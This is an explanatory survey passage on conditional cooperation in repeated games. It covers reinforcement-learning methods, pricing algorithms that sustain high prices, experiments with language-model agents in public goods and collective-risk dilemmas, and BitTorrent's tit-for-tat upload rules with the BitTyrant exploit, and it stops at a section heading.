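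Groups with imitators cleaned more and collected far more apples than groups of five selfish agents. The researchers scored how strongly each agent influenced the others' actions. In the version that counted cleaning, the innovator's influence on the imitators scored 0.97, compared with about 0.3 for other pairs. When copies of the trained innovator continued learning together without imitators, their contributions soon fell.

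A lone innovator has a strong incentive to contribute because all four imitators respond to it. In a five-player public goods game with r = 1.6, contributing lowers the innovator's payoff by 0.68, then raises it by 1.28 in the next round if all four copy the contribution. Under proportional tit-for-tat, only one player copies it on average, which raises the innovator's next-round payoff by 0.32. However, the imitators reciprocated because the researchers rewarded them for it, so the experiment doesn't show that selfish agents would choose to imitate.

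In *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2019) had all the other agents respond to whichever one defected. Each agent learns a cooperative policy for the whole group and, for every other player, a policy that holds that player's reward as low as possible. A defection is any departure from the cooperative policy outside agreed times for exploration. The others then punish the defector for a number of rounds equal to

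(gain from defecting) / (loss per round of punishment), rounded up.

In the public goods game, this is the same length of punishment that the all-or-none strategy needs.

The researchers tested three agents that could share a cake, rob it or poison it. Sharing gave each agent one-third, while a lone robber got one-half. If two agents poisoned the cake, the third could get nothing. The formula gives one round of punishment for this game, but the researchers generally found that adding a round made the method more robust. A selfish Q-learner playing against two of their agents learned to share and earned one-third.

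The method requires agents to see everyone's actions and rewards and to coordinate when they explore. Without that coordination, they could mistake a random trial for a defection. It also assumes that no two agents defect together.

*Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) studies groups whose members may not be able to help those who help them. For example, Ann can help only Ben, Ben only Carla, Carla only Dev, and Dev only Ann. Ordinary tit-for-tat fails here because Ben can't return Ann's favour.

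The agents keep a map of who has been helping whom and look for circles of help that lead back to themselves. An agent helps the next member of a circle if the previous member is also helping it. It measures how cooperative a move was by comparing the move's value under a policy of helping with its value under a selfish policy. The table gives the total reward per 100 steps for groups of four identical agents.

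| Agents | Two pairs who can help each other | One circle of four |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Ordinary tit-for-tat | 64.1 | 5.8 |
| Circular tit-for-tat | 67.1 | 65.3 |
| Always helpful | 67.8 | 67.8 |

The method depends heavily on accurate information about who is helping whom. In a test where the researchers gave the agents this information, a player in the circle earned 14.5 more per 100 steps by helping than by refusing. When the agents had to infer it from the moves, the player earned 16.0 more by refusing. Training also takes much more computation in larger groups, because the agents need a separate policy for each combination of members they might help, up to 16 for four agents and 1,024 for ten.

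Circular tit-for-tat suits favours between individuals, but members of a public goods game have no separate paths of help to follow or cut off.

### Learners that anticipate how others learn

The agents described so far respond to what others do. Another approach takes account of how the others are learning. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy to do better against the other agent's current policy. Under LOLA, the method that Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, an agent instead adjusts its policy θ₁ to increase

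V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where V₁ is its own expected reward, θ₂ is the other agent's policy and Δθ₂ is the change the other agent is about to make. That change depends on θ₁. If Ann starts to reciprocate, Ben's next adjustment will make him more cooperative, which benefits Ann. Two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma without any built-in instruction to reciprocate.

LOLA agents must know how the other agent learns, and they look only one adjustment ahead. They also assume the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is false if both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) addresses this inconsistency. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which applies the approach to language models, describes a different solution, M-FOS. An M-FOS agent learns from experience how its play changes the other agent's later behaviour, so it can plan over many adjustments.

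*Towards cooperation in learning games* applies tit-for-tat to the learning process. Its agents follow a plan for learning to cooperate, and they punish a partner who appears to be following a different plan. In two test games, they cooperated with copies of themselves and largely avoided exploitation by selfish learners.

More recent methods simplify the calculation and allow more than two agents. *LOQA* (2024) has an agent influence the other's estimates of what each action is worth. In 2025, Duque and colleagues showed that this amounts to a simple change in what the agent learns from. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives their rule, known as Advantage Alignment. A player's *advantage* is how much better an outcome is for that player than expected. In place of its own advantage alone, the agent uses

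own advantage + βδ × (own past advantages, discounted) × (sum of the others' advantages),

where β sets how much weight the agent gives to influencing others.

The rule pushes Ann towards actions that help the other players when recent rounds have gone better than expected for her, and towards actions that hurt them when recent rounds have gone worse. The result resembles tit-for-tat, except that Ann responds to how well she has done and not to any particular player, so in a group she treats a defector and a contributor alike. This is no disadvantage in a public goods game, where she couldn't single out the defector anyway.

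*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) pursues cooperation among agents that infer what kind of player they face from the interaction so far.

### Simulated sellers that learned to keep prices high

The best-known evidence that selfish learners can develop punishments comes from simulated markets. Two sellers earn the most together if both charge high prices, but each can take customers from the other by undercutting. Charging a high price therefore corresponds to contributing, although customers pay for this cooperation. Economists measure how well the sellers cooperate by the *profit gain*, which is 0 per cent at competitive profits and 100 per cent at monopoly profits.

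In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let Q-learners set prices without communicating. In the basic version, two sellers chose among 15 prices and remembered the prices from the last round. Their average profit gain was 85 per cent. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for one round, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as a temporary punishment followed by renewed cooperation. They found similar behaviour with more than two sellers.

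*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) uses a pricing algorithm with a rule much like win-stay, lose-shift. The algorithm charges the monopoly price if, in the last round, both sellers charged the monopoly price or both charged the competitive price.

Critics of the 2020 result doubted that real sellers would have time to learn such behaviour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) explains why Q-learning takes so long. With two sellers and 15 prices, each agent's table has 3,375 entries, and trying each one 20 times would take 67,500 rounds of exploration. During those rounds, both sellers set prices at random, so neither can learn that undercutting leads to punishment. The agents therefore need many more rounds with little exploration, for a total of about a million, which would take more than a century if prices changed every hour.

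If each agent remembers every seller's last price, its table has 50,625 entries with three sellers and 759,375 with four. In a public goods game with ten players, a player who sees only their own last move and the number of other contributors needs just 40 entries.

Frick replaced the table with neural networks, which can apply what they learn about one price to similar prices. Some pairs learned to punish price cuts within 50,000 rounds, or about six years if prices change hourly. The average profit gain was about 30 per cent with two sellers, 25 per cent with three and lower still with four. With four sellers, punishments took about 100,000 rounds to deter a sizeable share of price cuts. Even with two sellers, only 36 per cent of the one-round price cuts tested were unprofitable, although most of the profitable ones gained very little.

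Exploration also costs real sellers profits whenever they try bad prices. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) notes that studies which judge algorithms only by their final behaviour treat exploration as free. Prices also depend on what the algorithms learn from each round. Asker and colleagues found that prices typically fall to the competitive level if algorithms also estimate what they would have earned at the prices they didn't choose.

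### Whether the algorithms learned to punish

The most direct challenge to Calvano and colleagues' interpretation is that the price cuts may not have been punishments. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same simulated market and then switched off learning. As in the original study, when one seller cut its price, its rival did too, and both prices then recovered. But when one seller was forced to *raise* its price, the rival still cut its own in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. Epivent and Lambin had found the same response earlier.

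A rule that punishes any departure from the usual price could still deter undercutting, so the researchers also calculated each agent's best reply to its partner. A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, as the original interpretation would predict. The best reply, however, increased an agent's profits by 17.5 per cent on average. Both agents were playing a best reply in only one pair, so almost no pairs had reached a Nash equilibrium. The agents kept prices high because they had stopped exploring before they discovered the more profitable strategies.

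The agents also failed to cooperate with a player that punished undercutting. When the researchers matched them with a grim trigger strategy that began at a high price, 77 per cent undercut it within four rounds and permanently lost its cooperation. The agents had enough memory to play grim trigger themselves, since the researchers could write a working version into the same kind of table.

Cooperation depended on the partner. On a scale from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price, the original pairs averaged 0.67, but agents matched with partners from other pairs averaged 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar drop when they matched agents from different pairs and let them continue learning. Profit gains fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds.

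High prices among Q-learners trained together are therefore well established, but the evidence that threats sustain them is now weak. It is still unclear whether agents with neural networks learn to sustain high prices with threats. In the successful runs, Frick's agents responded to a price cut with one round of punishment and then gradually raised their prices. Of the one-round cuts that were unprofitable, 83 per cent were still unprofitable when repeated for five rounds. These tests are less demanding than calculating the best reply, and Frick did not match agents from different runs, leaving that to future research.

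## Experiments with language-model agents

Language models can play a public goods game without being trained on it. In each round, the experimenter sends the model the rules and the players' past moves, and the model replies with a contribution. Many models contribute a large share of what they have. They may be responding to the other players' contributions, as reciprocal strategies require, or they may contribute this much whatever the others do.

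### Why copies of one model cannot settle the question

Suppose four copies of an agent play the game with r = 1.6 and all contribute in every round. They could be using the grim trigger, strict tit-for-tat or unconditional contribution, because these strategies prescribe different moves only after someone defects.

If a player who always defects replaces one agent in a group of copies of the same model, unconditional contributors keep contributing, while agents that use strict tit-for-tat stop in the second round. To tell these strategies apart, experimenters therefore have to vary the other players' behavior, for example by adding scripted players or mixing different models.

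### A game with a target

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, did both in 3,950 games. They tested five commercially available models: Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic), Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google), GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI), Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) and Grok 4.20 (xAI).

The game is a *collective-risk dilemma*. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool and then sees what everyone else contributed. If the pool reaches 120 units by the end, all players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p. An equal split of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

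In the linear game that most of this theory describes, a player always earns more by defecting in a known last round. A target can remove that incentive. Suppose everyone in the target game has paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds, so the pool holds 108. A player who skips the last payment while the others pay saves 2 units, but the group misses the target. That player's expected savings are then 22(1 − p) instead of 20, which is a loss whenever the risk p is above about 9 per cent.

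Players can therefore have a reason to contribute even if nobody would retaliate. If p is at least 0.5, an equal split is a Nash equilibrium without any threats. Below 0.5, the group does best if everyone contributes nothing and takes the risk. Reaching the target is not evidence that a group's members used tit-for-tat or a trigger strategy.

The researchers first had six copies of each model play at 11 levels of risk, from 0 to 100 per cent. The payoffs below are averages over all 11 levels, and the best possible average is 25.5.

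| Model | Units contributed per player at zero risk | Groups that reached the target | Expected payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

Every model except Grok contributed about an equal share at every positive level of risk, whether or not the target was worth reaching. Four of the five models also contributed at zero risk, where there is no catastrophe to prevent. Extreme caution might explain the contributions at positive risk, but it cannot explain those at zero risk.

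The agents played very differently, in ways the success rates don't show. Gemini and Grok both reached the target in every game, but Grok's agents kept contributing after their group had reached it. Qwen's agents usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so their groups missed a target they would have reached by repeating their previous contributions.

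The prompt contained two hints at an equal split. Removing them did not lower any model's contributions, and an agent can work out the split by dividing 120 by six players and ten rounds. Telling the agents that only their own final payoff mattered had a larger effect. Claude and Gemini then contributed almost nothing at zero risk, but still gave a full share at a risk of 10 per cent. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at 10 per cent (7.7 units) and a full share at 90 per cent (20.1).

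Some models could identify the better strategy but did not follow it. When the researchers asked separately which strategy would earn more, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly at both low and high risk. The agents they asked still contributed almost the same amount at both risk levels.

### Scripted partners

In 1,000 of the games, a single agent played with five scripted partners who all followed the same rule. Depending on the game, the partners always contributed 0 units, always contributed 2, always contributed 4, or copied the group. Partners who copied the group contributed 2 units in the first round and, in each later round, the allowed amount closest to the others' average contribution in the previous round.

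The copying rule resembles tit-for-tat but never punishes a lone defector. If the agent contributes nothing, each partner sees one player at 0 and four at 2. The average is 1.6, which rounds to 2, so the partners keep contributing 2 units whatever the agent does, just as players with a tolerant threshold ignore a single defection. These games therefore cannot show whether a threat of retaliation would make an agent contribute.

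No model consistently played the best response to its partners. The agents played exactly optimally in only 186 of the 1,000 games, and in all of those the best response was an equal share, which most agents tended to contribute anyway. When the partners always gave 0 or always gave 4, the agent's contributions could not affect the outcome, so the best response was to contribute nothing, but no model did so consistently.

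An agent that doesn't know its partners are scripted may reasonably contribute for a few rounds to see what they do. But the outcome is usually settled after about six rounds, because by then the pool is either full or too far behind to fill even if everyone contributed the maximum. The table shows the average number of units an agent contributed before and after that point.

| Model | Before, partners give 0 | Before, partners give 4 | After, partners give 0 | After, partners give 4 |
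|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.3 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Three of the models almost stopped contributing once the outcome was settled, so they were not following a completely fixed habit. Partner type explained between 69 and 92 per cent of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok, while the level of risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5 per cent.

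While the outcome was still undecided, only Claude contributed more when its partners were generous, as a conditional cooperator would. The other four contributed less, which is the opposite of tit-for-tat but reasonable in a target game, where generous partners make one's own contribution unnecessary.

### How one missed payment sank mixed groups

The researchers also tested six-agent groups that mixed two models, with every split from one to five agents of each. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

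The cause was that Qwen tended to contribute nothing in the last round. When the pool was short by exactly one round of equal shares, Qwen contributed nothing in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for Gemini. Since Gemini's agents contributed exactly their share, the group had no surplus to cover the missing 2 units. Groups of Claude or Grok agents contributed more than necessary and could cover the shortfall.

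Mixed groups containing Qwen failed 323 times. Huynh and colleagues calculate that 92 per cent of these groups would have succeeded if Qwen's agents had paid 2 units in the last round and the other agents' moves had stayed the same. This problem did not show up when Gemini played only with copies of itself.

### Which model spreads when agents copy success

The researchers then used the payoffs from these games to simulate a population in which agents switch to models that earn more. The probability of switching follows the same formula as in Hilbe and colleagues' evolutionary simulations.

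When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen, which contributed least compared with the rest of its group. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 90 per cent and one Qwen agent makes a group of Gemini agents miss the target by 2 units. The Qwen agent has 22 units left, with an expected value of 2.2 given the risk, while each Gemini agent has 20, with an expected value of 2. The Qwen agent does better than the others, although everyone would have kept about 20 units if it had contributed enough to reach the target. At this level of risk, simulated groups reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent if models were chosen at random.

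In a population of 30 that forms groups at random, agents also compare themselves with members of other groups. Many Gemini agents belong to groups that reach the target, and they earn far more than a Qwen agent that made its own group fail. Selection favoured Gemini at risks of 50 and 90 per cent, a change that already appeared in populations of seven or eight agents. At a risk of 10 per cent, Qwen still did best in both populations. These results changed when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the models.

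### Whether reasoning makes agents defect

In a linear public goods game, contributing lowers an agent's own payoff in every round, so one might expect an agent that calculates carefully to defect more. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary language models with *reasoning models*, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering.

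Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each per round and r = 1.6. In each round, every agent first chose between two groups, only one of which let members reward or fine each other. The table shows the average contribution and how often agents contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Type | Average contribution | Five tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 0% |
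| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |

The reasoning models contributed less than the ordinary models, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the reasoning models all came from OpenAI and differ from the ordinary ones in more than how long they reason. The three versions of o3-mini are more alike, and their average contribution rose with reasoning effort, although the high-effort version played only one game.

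Some of the gap in contributions may also come from which group the agents joined. Llama's agents joined the group with rewards and fines almost every time, while o1-mini's agents did so 28 per cent of the time. These choices affect the marginal return, which falls as the group grows, from 0.8 in a group of two to 0.23 in a group of seven.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found four patterns in contributions over time. The ordinary models' contributions rose or stayed high, o1-mini's fell towards zero, and those of o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini fluctuated. Low- and medium-effort o3-mini contributed around 10 tokens throughout, the clearest sign of a fixed habit.

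More recent models may differ less in this respect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four dilemmas, including a three-player public goods game with r = 1.5. In one-round games, all the models, both reasoning and non-reasoning, consistently defected. Repeating the games gave the agents a reason to cooperate, but cooperation fell sharply when their partners varied. Agents cooperated more reliably when they could sign contracts to pay each other for contributing, or let a neutral mediator choose their moves.

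### Payoffs, languages and model size

Several of the researchers who studied the target game had earlier studied a linear game. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), groups of three agents played ten rounds and were told that the tenth would be the last. The multiplication factor was 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9, and the prompts were in English or Vietnamese. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large.

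In the first rounds, agents contributed about 40 to 60 per cent of the time. Contributions then fell, more steeply in Vietnamese than in English, and by the end the agents mostly defected. Agents generally contributed more when r was higher. Equilibrium theory does not predict this for selfish players who know which round is last, but people also tend to contribute more when the marginal return is higher.

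A one-line instruction about personality had a very large effect. Agents that the prompt described as selfish contributed at most about 2 per cent of the time. The decline over the ten rounds may have been a reaction to other agents' defections or to the approaching end of the game, and the experiment does not separate the two.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) told agents what the other players contributed on average and asked how they would respond, a method Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr had used with people. The game had four players, ten rounds and a marginal return of 0.4, and all the models came from the Qwen 2.5 family.

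The larger models responded more strongly to what others contributed. When the other players' average contribution rose by one token, a model with 1.5 billion parameters contributed 0.12 to 0.23 tokens more, and one with 32 billion contributed 0.47 to 0.70 more. The larger model's response was close to the 0.5 to 0.7 typical of people who contribute conditionally.

In the repeated game, however, contributions stayed flat or rose slightly at every model size, while people's contributions in the same game fell by 0.91 tokens per round. Teo concludes that the agents pick a contribution level to suit the type of game and do not update it during play.

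Flat contributions alone do not show whether agents respond to one another. If four copies of a model all start at 10 tokens and each matches the others' average, they stay at 10 however strongly they would react to a change. Contributions in human groups decline partly because the members differ from one another.

Teo's evidence about endings supports his conclusion better. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, as the theory of repeated games suggests. But when the last round was known, the model still contributed its usual amount in that round at all but one of the randomness settings he tried. It seems to have responded to the description of the game without working out what a last round implies.

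### Adding a contributor or a defector

Agents have responded more clearly to scripted players in the linear game. The review *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024) describes an early experiment in which agents running Claude 2.1 played in a network with one agent that never contributed. That agent's direct neighbours significantly reduced their contributions in later rounds, and agents two links away reduced theirs by less.

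In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced none, one or two of the agents in groups of ten, with r = 3, with scripted players who always contributed everything. The other agents ran GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3, and in each of ten rounds they chose what fraction of their accumulated wealth to contribute.

Without scripted players, contributions started at about 55 per cent of wealth and fell by an estimated 3 percentage points per round. One scripted contributor almost stopped the decline, and with two, contributions rose slightly. Letting agents see each individual's contribution, not just the average, had about the same effect as one scripted contributor.

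The agents seem to have responded to the scripted players by matching a higher average contribution, as people who contribute conditionally do. Deterrence cannot explain the effect, because the scripted players contributed regardless of what the others did. A selfish agent that understood this would have ignored them.

The agents matched it imperfectly. They also predicted what the others would contribute, and in groups with scripted players they gave about 4 percentage points less, relative to their own predictions, than in groups without scripted players. The researchers then moved the agents to a single round with strangers, where earlier play with scripted contributors had no significant overall effect on what they gave.

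### Long games with an uncertain end

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) told agents that each round had a 99 per cent chance of being followed by another, which gave the games the uncertain end that the grim trigger and tit-for-tat need. Groups of three copies of the same model played for up to 500 rounds. With three players and a continuation probability of δ = 0.99, the grim trigger is an equilibrium of the standard public goods game at any multiplication factor above about 1.007.

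The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see. The table gives the share of moves that were contributions.

| Model | No past rounds | Last 2 rounds | Last 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 11% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 4% | 83% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 75% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 66% | 75% | 50% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8% | 74% | 53% |
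| GPT-OSS-20B | 4% | 44% | 5% |

Players who cannot see past rounds cannot reward or punish anyone, so defecting is their best choice. Most of the models defected when they could see no past rounds and contributed much more when they could see two, so their contributions were not a completely fixed habit.

Five of the seven models contributed less when they could see 80 rounds. A longer record should not make cooperation harder for players using strict tit-for-tat, who look only at the last round. Liu and colleagues suggest that a stray defection leads to retaliation, and that both stay in the record and prompt further defections. This resembles the grim trigger, under which an old defection still counts. According to *Coopshift* (2026), the training that models receive after learning to predict text amplifies the problem.

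Groups that mixed different memory lengths produced similar results. When one agent with a two-round memory played with two agents with 80-round memories, the agent with the shorter memory generally contributed more. With GPT-OSS-20B, the gap was 33 percentage points.

To check that the content of the record mattered and not its length, the researchers showed agents in a two-player trust game 80 past rounds, but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. This is direct evidence that the record affects what agents do. However, the record also contained the agent's own past moves, so an agent might have been continuing its own pattern rather than responding to its partner.

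Liu and colleagues also removed the decline by training Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits. The retrained model contributed in almost every round, regardless of how much of the past it saw. The researchers did not select the examples by the move that followed the reasoning, but 98 per cent of them ended in a contribution, so the training may have taught the model to contribute unconditionally. They report no games in which the retrained model faced a persistent defector, and it is unclear whether it would still retaliate.

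### Looking for tit-for-tat and the grim trigger

None of these experiments instructs language-model agents to play tit-for-tat or a grim trigger in a group. Some researchers have paired models with scripted players that use such strategies. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), a model plays a two-player public goods game lasting up to five rounds, and the prompt states which rule its partner follows. This removes doubt about what the partner will do, but tests with larger groups would need several such partners.

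*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers. The models played 38 games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Their opponents included scripted players using tit-for-tat and the grim trigger. The prompt always stated the number of rounds, usually ten.

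Affonso combined the results of all the cooperation games and calculated how often a model cooperated after its opponent had cooperated and after its opponent had defected.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

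The first four models clearly responded to their opponents, while GPT-5 Nano almost always defected. Affonso describes Claude Opus 4.6 as close to tit-for-tat and the Gemini 3 models as close to a grim trigger, because they forgave less. But exact tit-for-tat never cooperates right after an opponent's defection either. When an opponent who has defected starts cooperating again, tit-for-tat returns to cooperation and a grim trigger keeps defecting. These rates combine that case with uninterrupted cooperation.

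Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half of the time through round 9 but never in round 10, the last round, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round 10. A selfish player should switch to defection in the last round against a scripted tit-for-tat player, which will not defect early in anticipation of the end. In the standard version of the game, cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns 32 points, compared with 30 for always cooperating and 30 for defecting in both of the last two rounds.

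Huynh and colleagues (2025) tried to identify language models' strategies from their moves. They trained a program on simulated games to recognise four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay/lose-shift. They then applied it to two-player games between language models. Its most common label was win-stay/lose-shift for Llama 3.1 405B (47 per cent) and GPT-4o (34 per cent), and tit-for-tat for Mistral Large (30 per cent). They did not apply it to their three-player game.

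These labels are uncertain because the moves in ten rounds often fit several strategies. If both players always cooperate, their moves fit every strategy on the list except always defect, and they also fit grim trigger, which was not on the list. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used the same four strategies in 10,000 two-player games and described the result only as a resemblance.

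The agents also seem to have acted out of habit, since an agent's own last move generally influenced its next move more than its partner's last move did. Under tit-for-tat, only the partner's last move would matter.

### How the designs limit these results

In many of these games, the agents were told when play would end. In a linear game, a known end removes the theoretical basis for trigger strategies, so neither continued contributions nor a decline can show whether the threat of retaliation works among agents. The experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Tewolde and colleagues avoid this problem, as do some of the games run by Hu and colleagues and by Teo.

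Prompts can also suggest what to do. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) uses a four-player game with a target of 60, where the equal share of 15 is as easy to work out as the 2 units per round in the six-player game. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses a linear game with ten players and r = 5. Its prompt tells agents that everyone gains when contributions are high and that they should consider how their choice will affect later rounds. Agents that contribute under such a prompt may simply be following its advice.

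Multiplying all payoffs by the same number should not affect cooperation, because the cost c cancels out of the conditions for the grim trigger and tit-for-tat. Han and colleagues found that it changed cooperation substantially, raising it in some language models and lowering it in others.

The same model can behave very differently from one experiment to another. Llama-3.3-70B was the most generous model in the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, and in the experiment by Liu and colleagues it contributed in almost every round once it could see earlier rounds. In Affonso's games, it cooperated only 14 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated, and slightly more often after its opponent had defected.

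Most of the models were also small, inexpensive or already dated when the experiments were run. Affonso included leading models of early 2026, but they played each scripted opponent only once per game. His comparison over time suggests that results for one model are weak evidence of how its successors will behave. Cooperation fell from 50 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8 per cent with Gemini 2.0 to 57 per cent with Gemini 3.

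## Conditional cooperation in deployed software

File-sharing programs and pricing software play repeated games with real stakes, unlike language-model agents in experiments. People who share files give up bandwidth, and petrol stations that keep their prices high risk losing customers to cheaper rivals.

### How BitTorrent rewards uploading

BitTorrent distributes large files by having the people who are downloading a file also send parts of it to each other. The people sharing one file form a *swarm*. Members download from each other, so the swarm as a whole can download only as fast as its members upload. But uploading uses a member's bandwidth, so each member has a reason to download without uploading.

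Cohen (2003), in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent*, explains how his program deals with this problem by using a variant of tit-for-tat:

1. A server gives the program a random list of other members to connect to.
2. The program first downloads a piece of the file chosen at random, so that it soon has something to offer. After that, it generally looks for the pieces that the fewest of its neighbours have.
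3. It uploads to a fixed number of neighbours, normally four, and favours those that have recently sent it data the fastest. It measures their speed over about 20 seconds and reconsiders its choice every ten.
4. One upload at any time is a trial, which goes to a neighbour regardless of what that neighbour has sent. The trial moves to another neighbour every 30 seconds.
5. If a neighbour sends nothing for more than a minute, the program stops uploading to it except as a trial.

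Cohen compares the trial uploads to tit-for-tat's contribution in the first round. Without them, two strangers would each wait for the other to start. He chose the short memory because the value of a connection changes quickly. Earlier versions, which counted how much each neighbour had sent over a long period, performed poorly for this reason.

### Why a response reaches only the defector

BitTorrent can split cooperation in a swarm of hundreds into many exchanges between two members, because each upload has a single recipient. Farmers can't do the same with the clearing of a shared canal, which benefits all of them. If Ann stops uploading to Ben, Ben's program soon drops her and uploads to Carla instead. Ann loses Ben's data, but the other members are no worse off.

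However, Ben's rule is not quite tit-for-tat, because Ann can lose her place without changing her behaviour if another neighbour starts uploading to Ben faster than she does. Levin, LaCurts and colleagues argue in *BitTorrent is an Auction* that an auction describes the system better.

### How a strategic program gained

A BitTorrent program divides its upload capacity equally among the neighbours it has chosen. A neighbour therefore gets no more from the program by uploading to it faster than it takes to keep its place, just as a bidder in an auction gains nothing by offering much more than it takes to win.

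*Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?* (Piatek, Isdal and colleagues, 2007) estimated how much more members uploaded than they needed to for their neighbours to reciprocate. Its model used the upload speeds of real BitTorrent users, observed at about 300,000 internet addresses. A member who sent each neighbour 100 kilobytes per second could cut this to 15 and lower the chance of reciprocation by only about 1 per cent, so about 85 per cent of the upload was unnecessary. A further cut to 10 would lower the chance by roughly 40 per cent.

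The researchers built a program called BitTyrant to exploit this. For each neighbour, it estimates how much it must upload to get a response and how much it will receive in return. It uploads first to the neighbours that offer the most download per unit of upload and continues down the list until it has used up its capacity. If a neighbour responds for three rounds in a row, BitTyrant sends it 10 per cent less. If a neighbour fails to respond, BitTyrant offers 20 per cent more.

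Piatek and colleagues ran BitTyrant alongside the most popular BitTorrent program of the time in 114 real swarms, with the same upload limit for both. BitTyrant's downloads were typically 1.72 times as fast, and a quarter were at least twice as fast. BitTyrant still reciprocated, but it sent each neighbour just enough to keep receiving data and used the upload capacity it saved to get more neighbours to reciprocate. Like players with a tolerant threshold, the ordinary programs did not react to reduced uploads that stayed above their cut-off.

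Members gained from using BitTyrant whether or not others did, but if everyone used it, average performance could fall. Download times depended on fast members uploading more than they needed to, and BitTyrant removed much of that surplus. BitTorrent worked well partly because most people kept the default settings of programs that uploaded more than necessary.

The trial uploads were another weak point. Members with very slow connections almost never earned a regular place, yet they received more data than they sent because other members kept giving them trials. Some programs gave fewer trials to neighbours that had taken more than they had given. A cheat could get around this by disconnecting and returning under a new identity, unless the others kept a record of internet addresses. Any rule that is generous to strangers has this problem if known defectors can easily change identity.

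### Sharing after the download is finished

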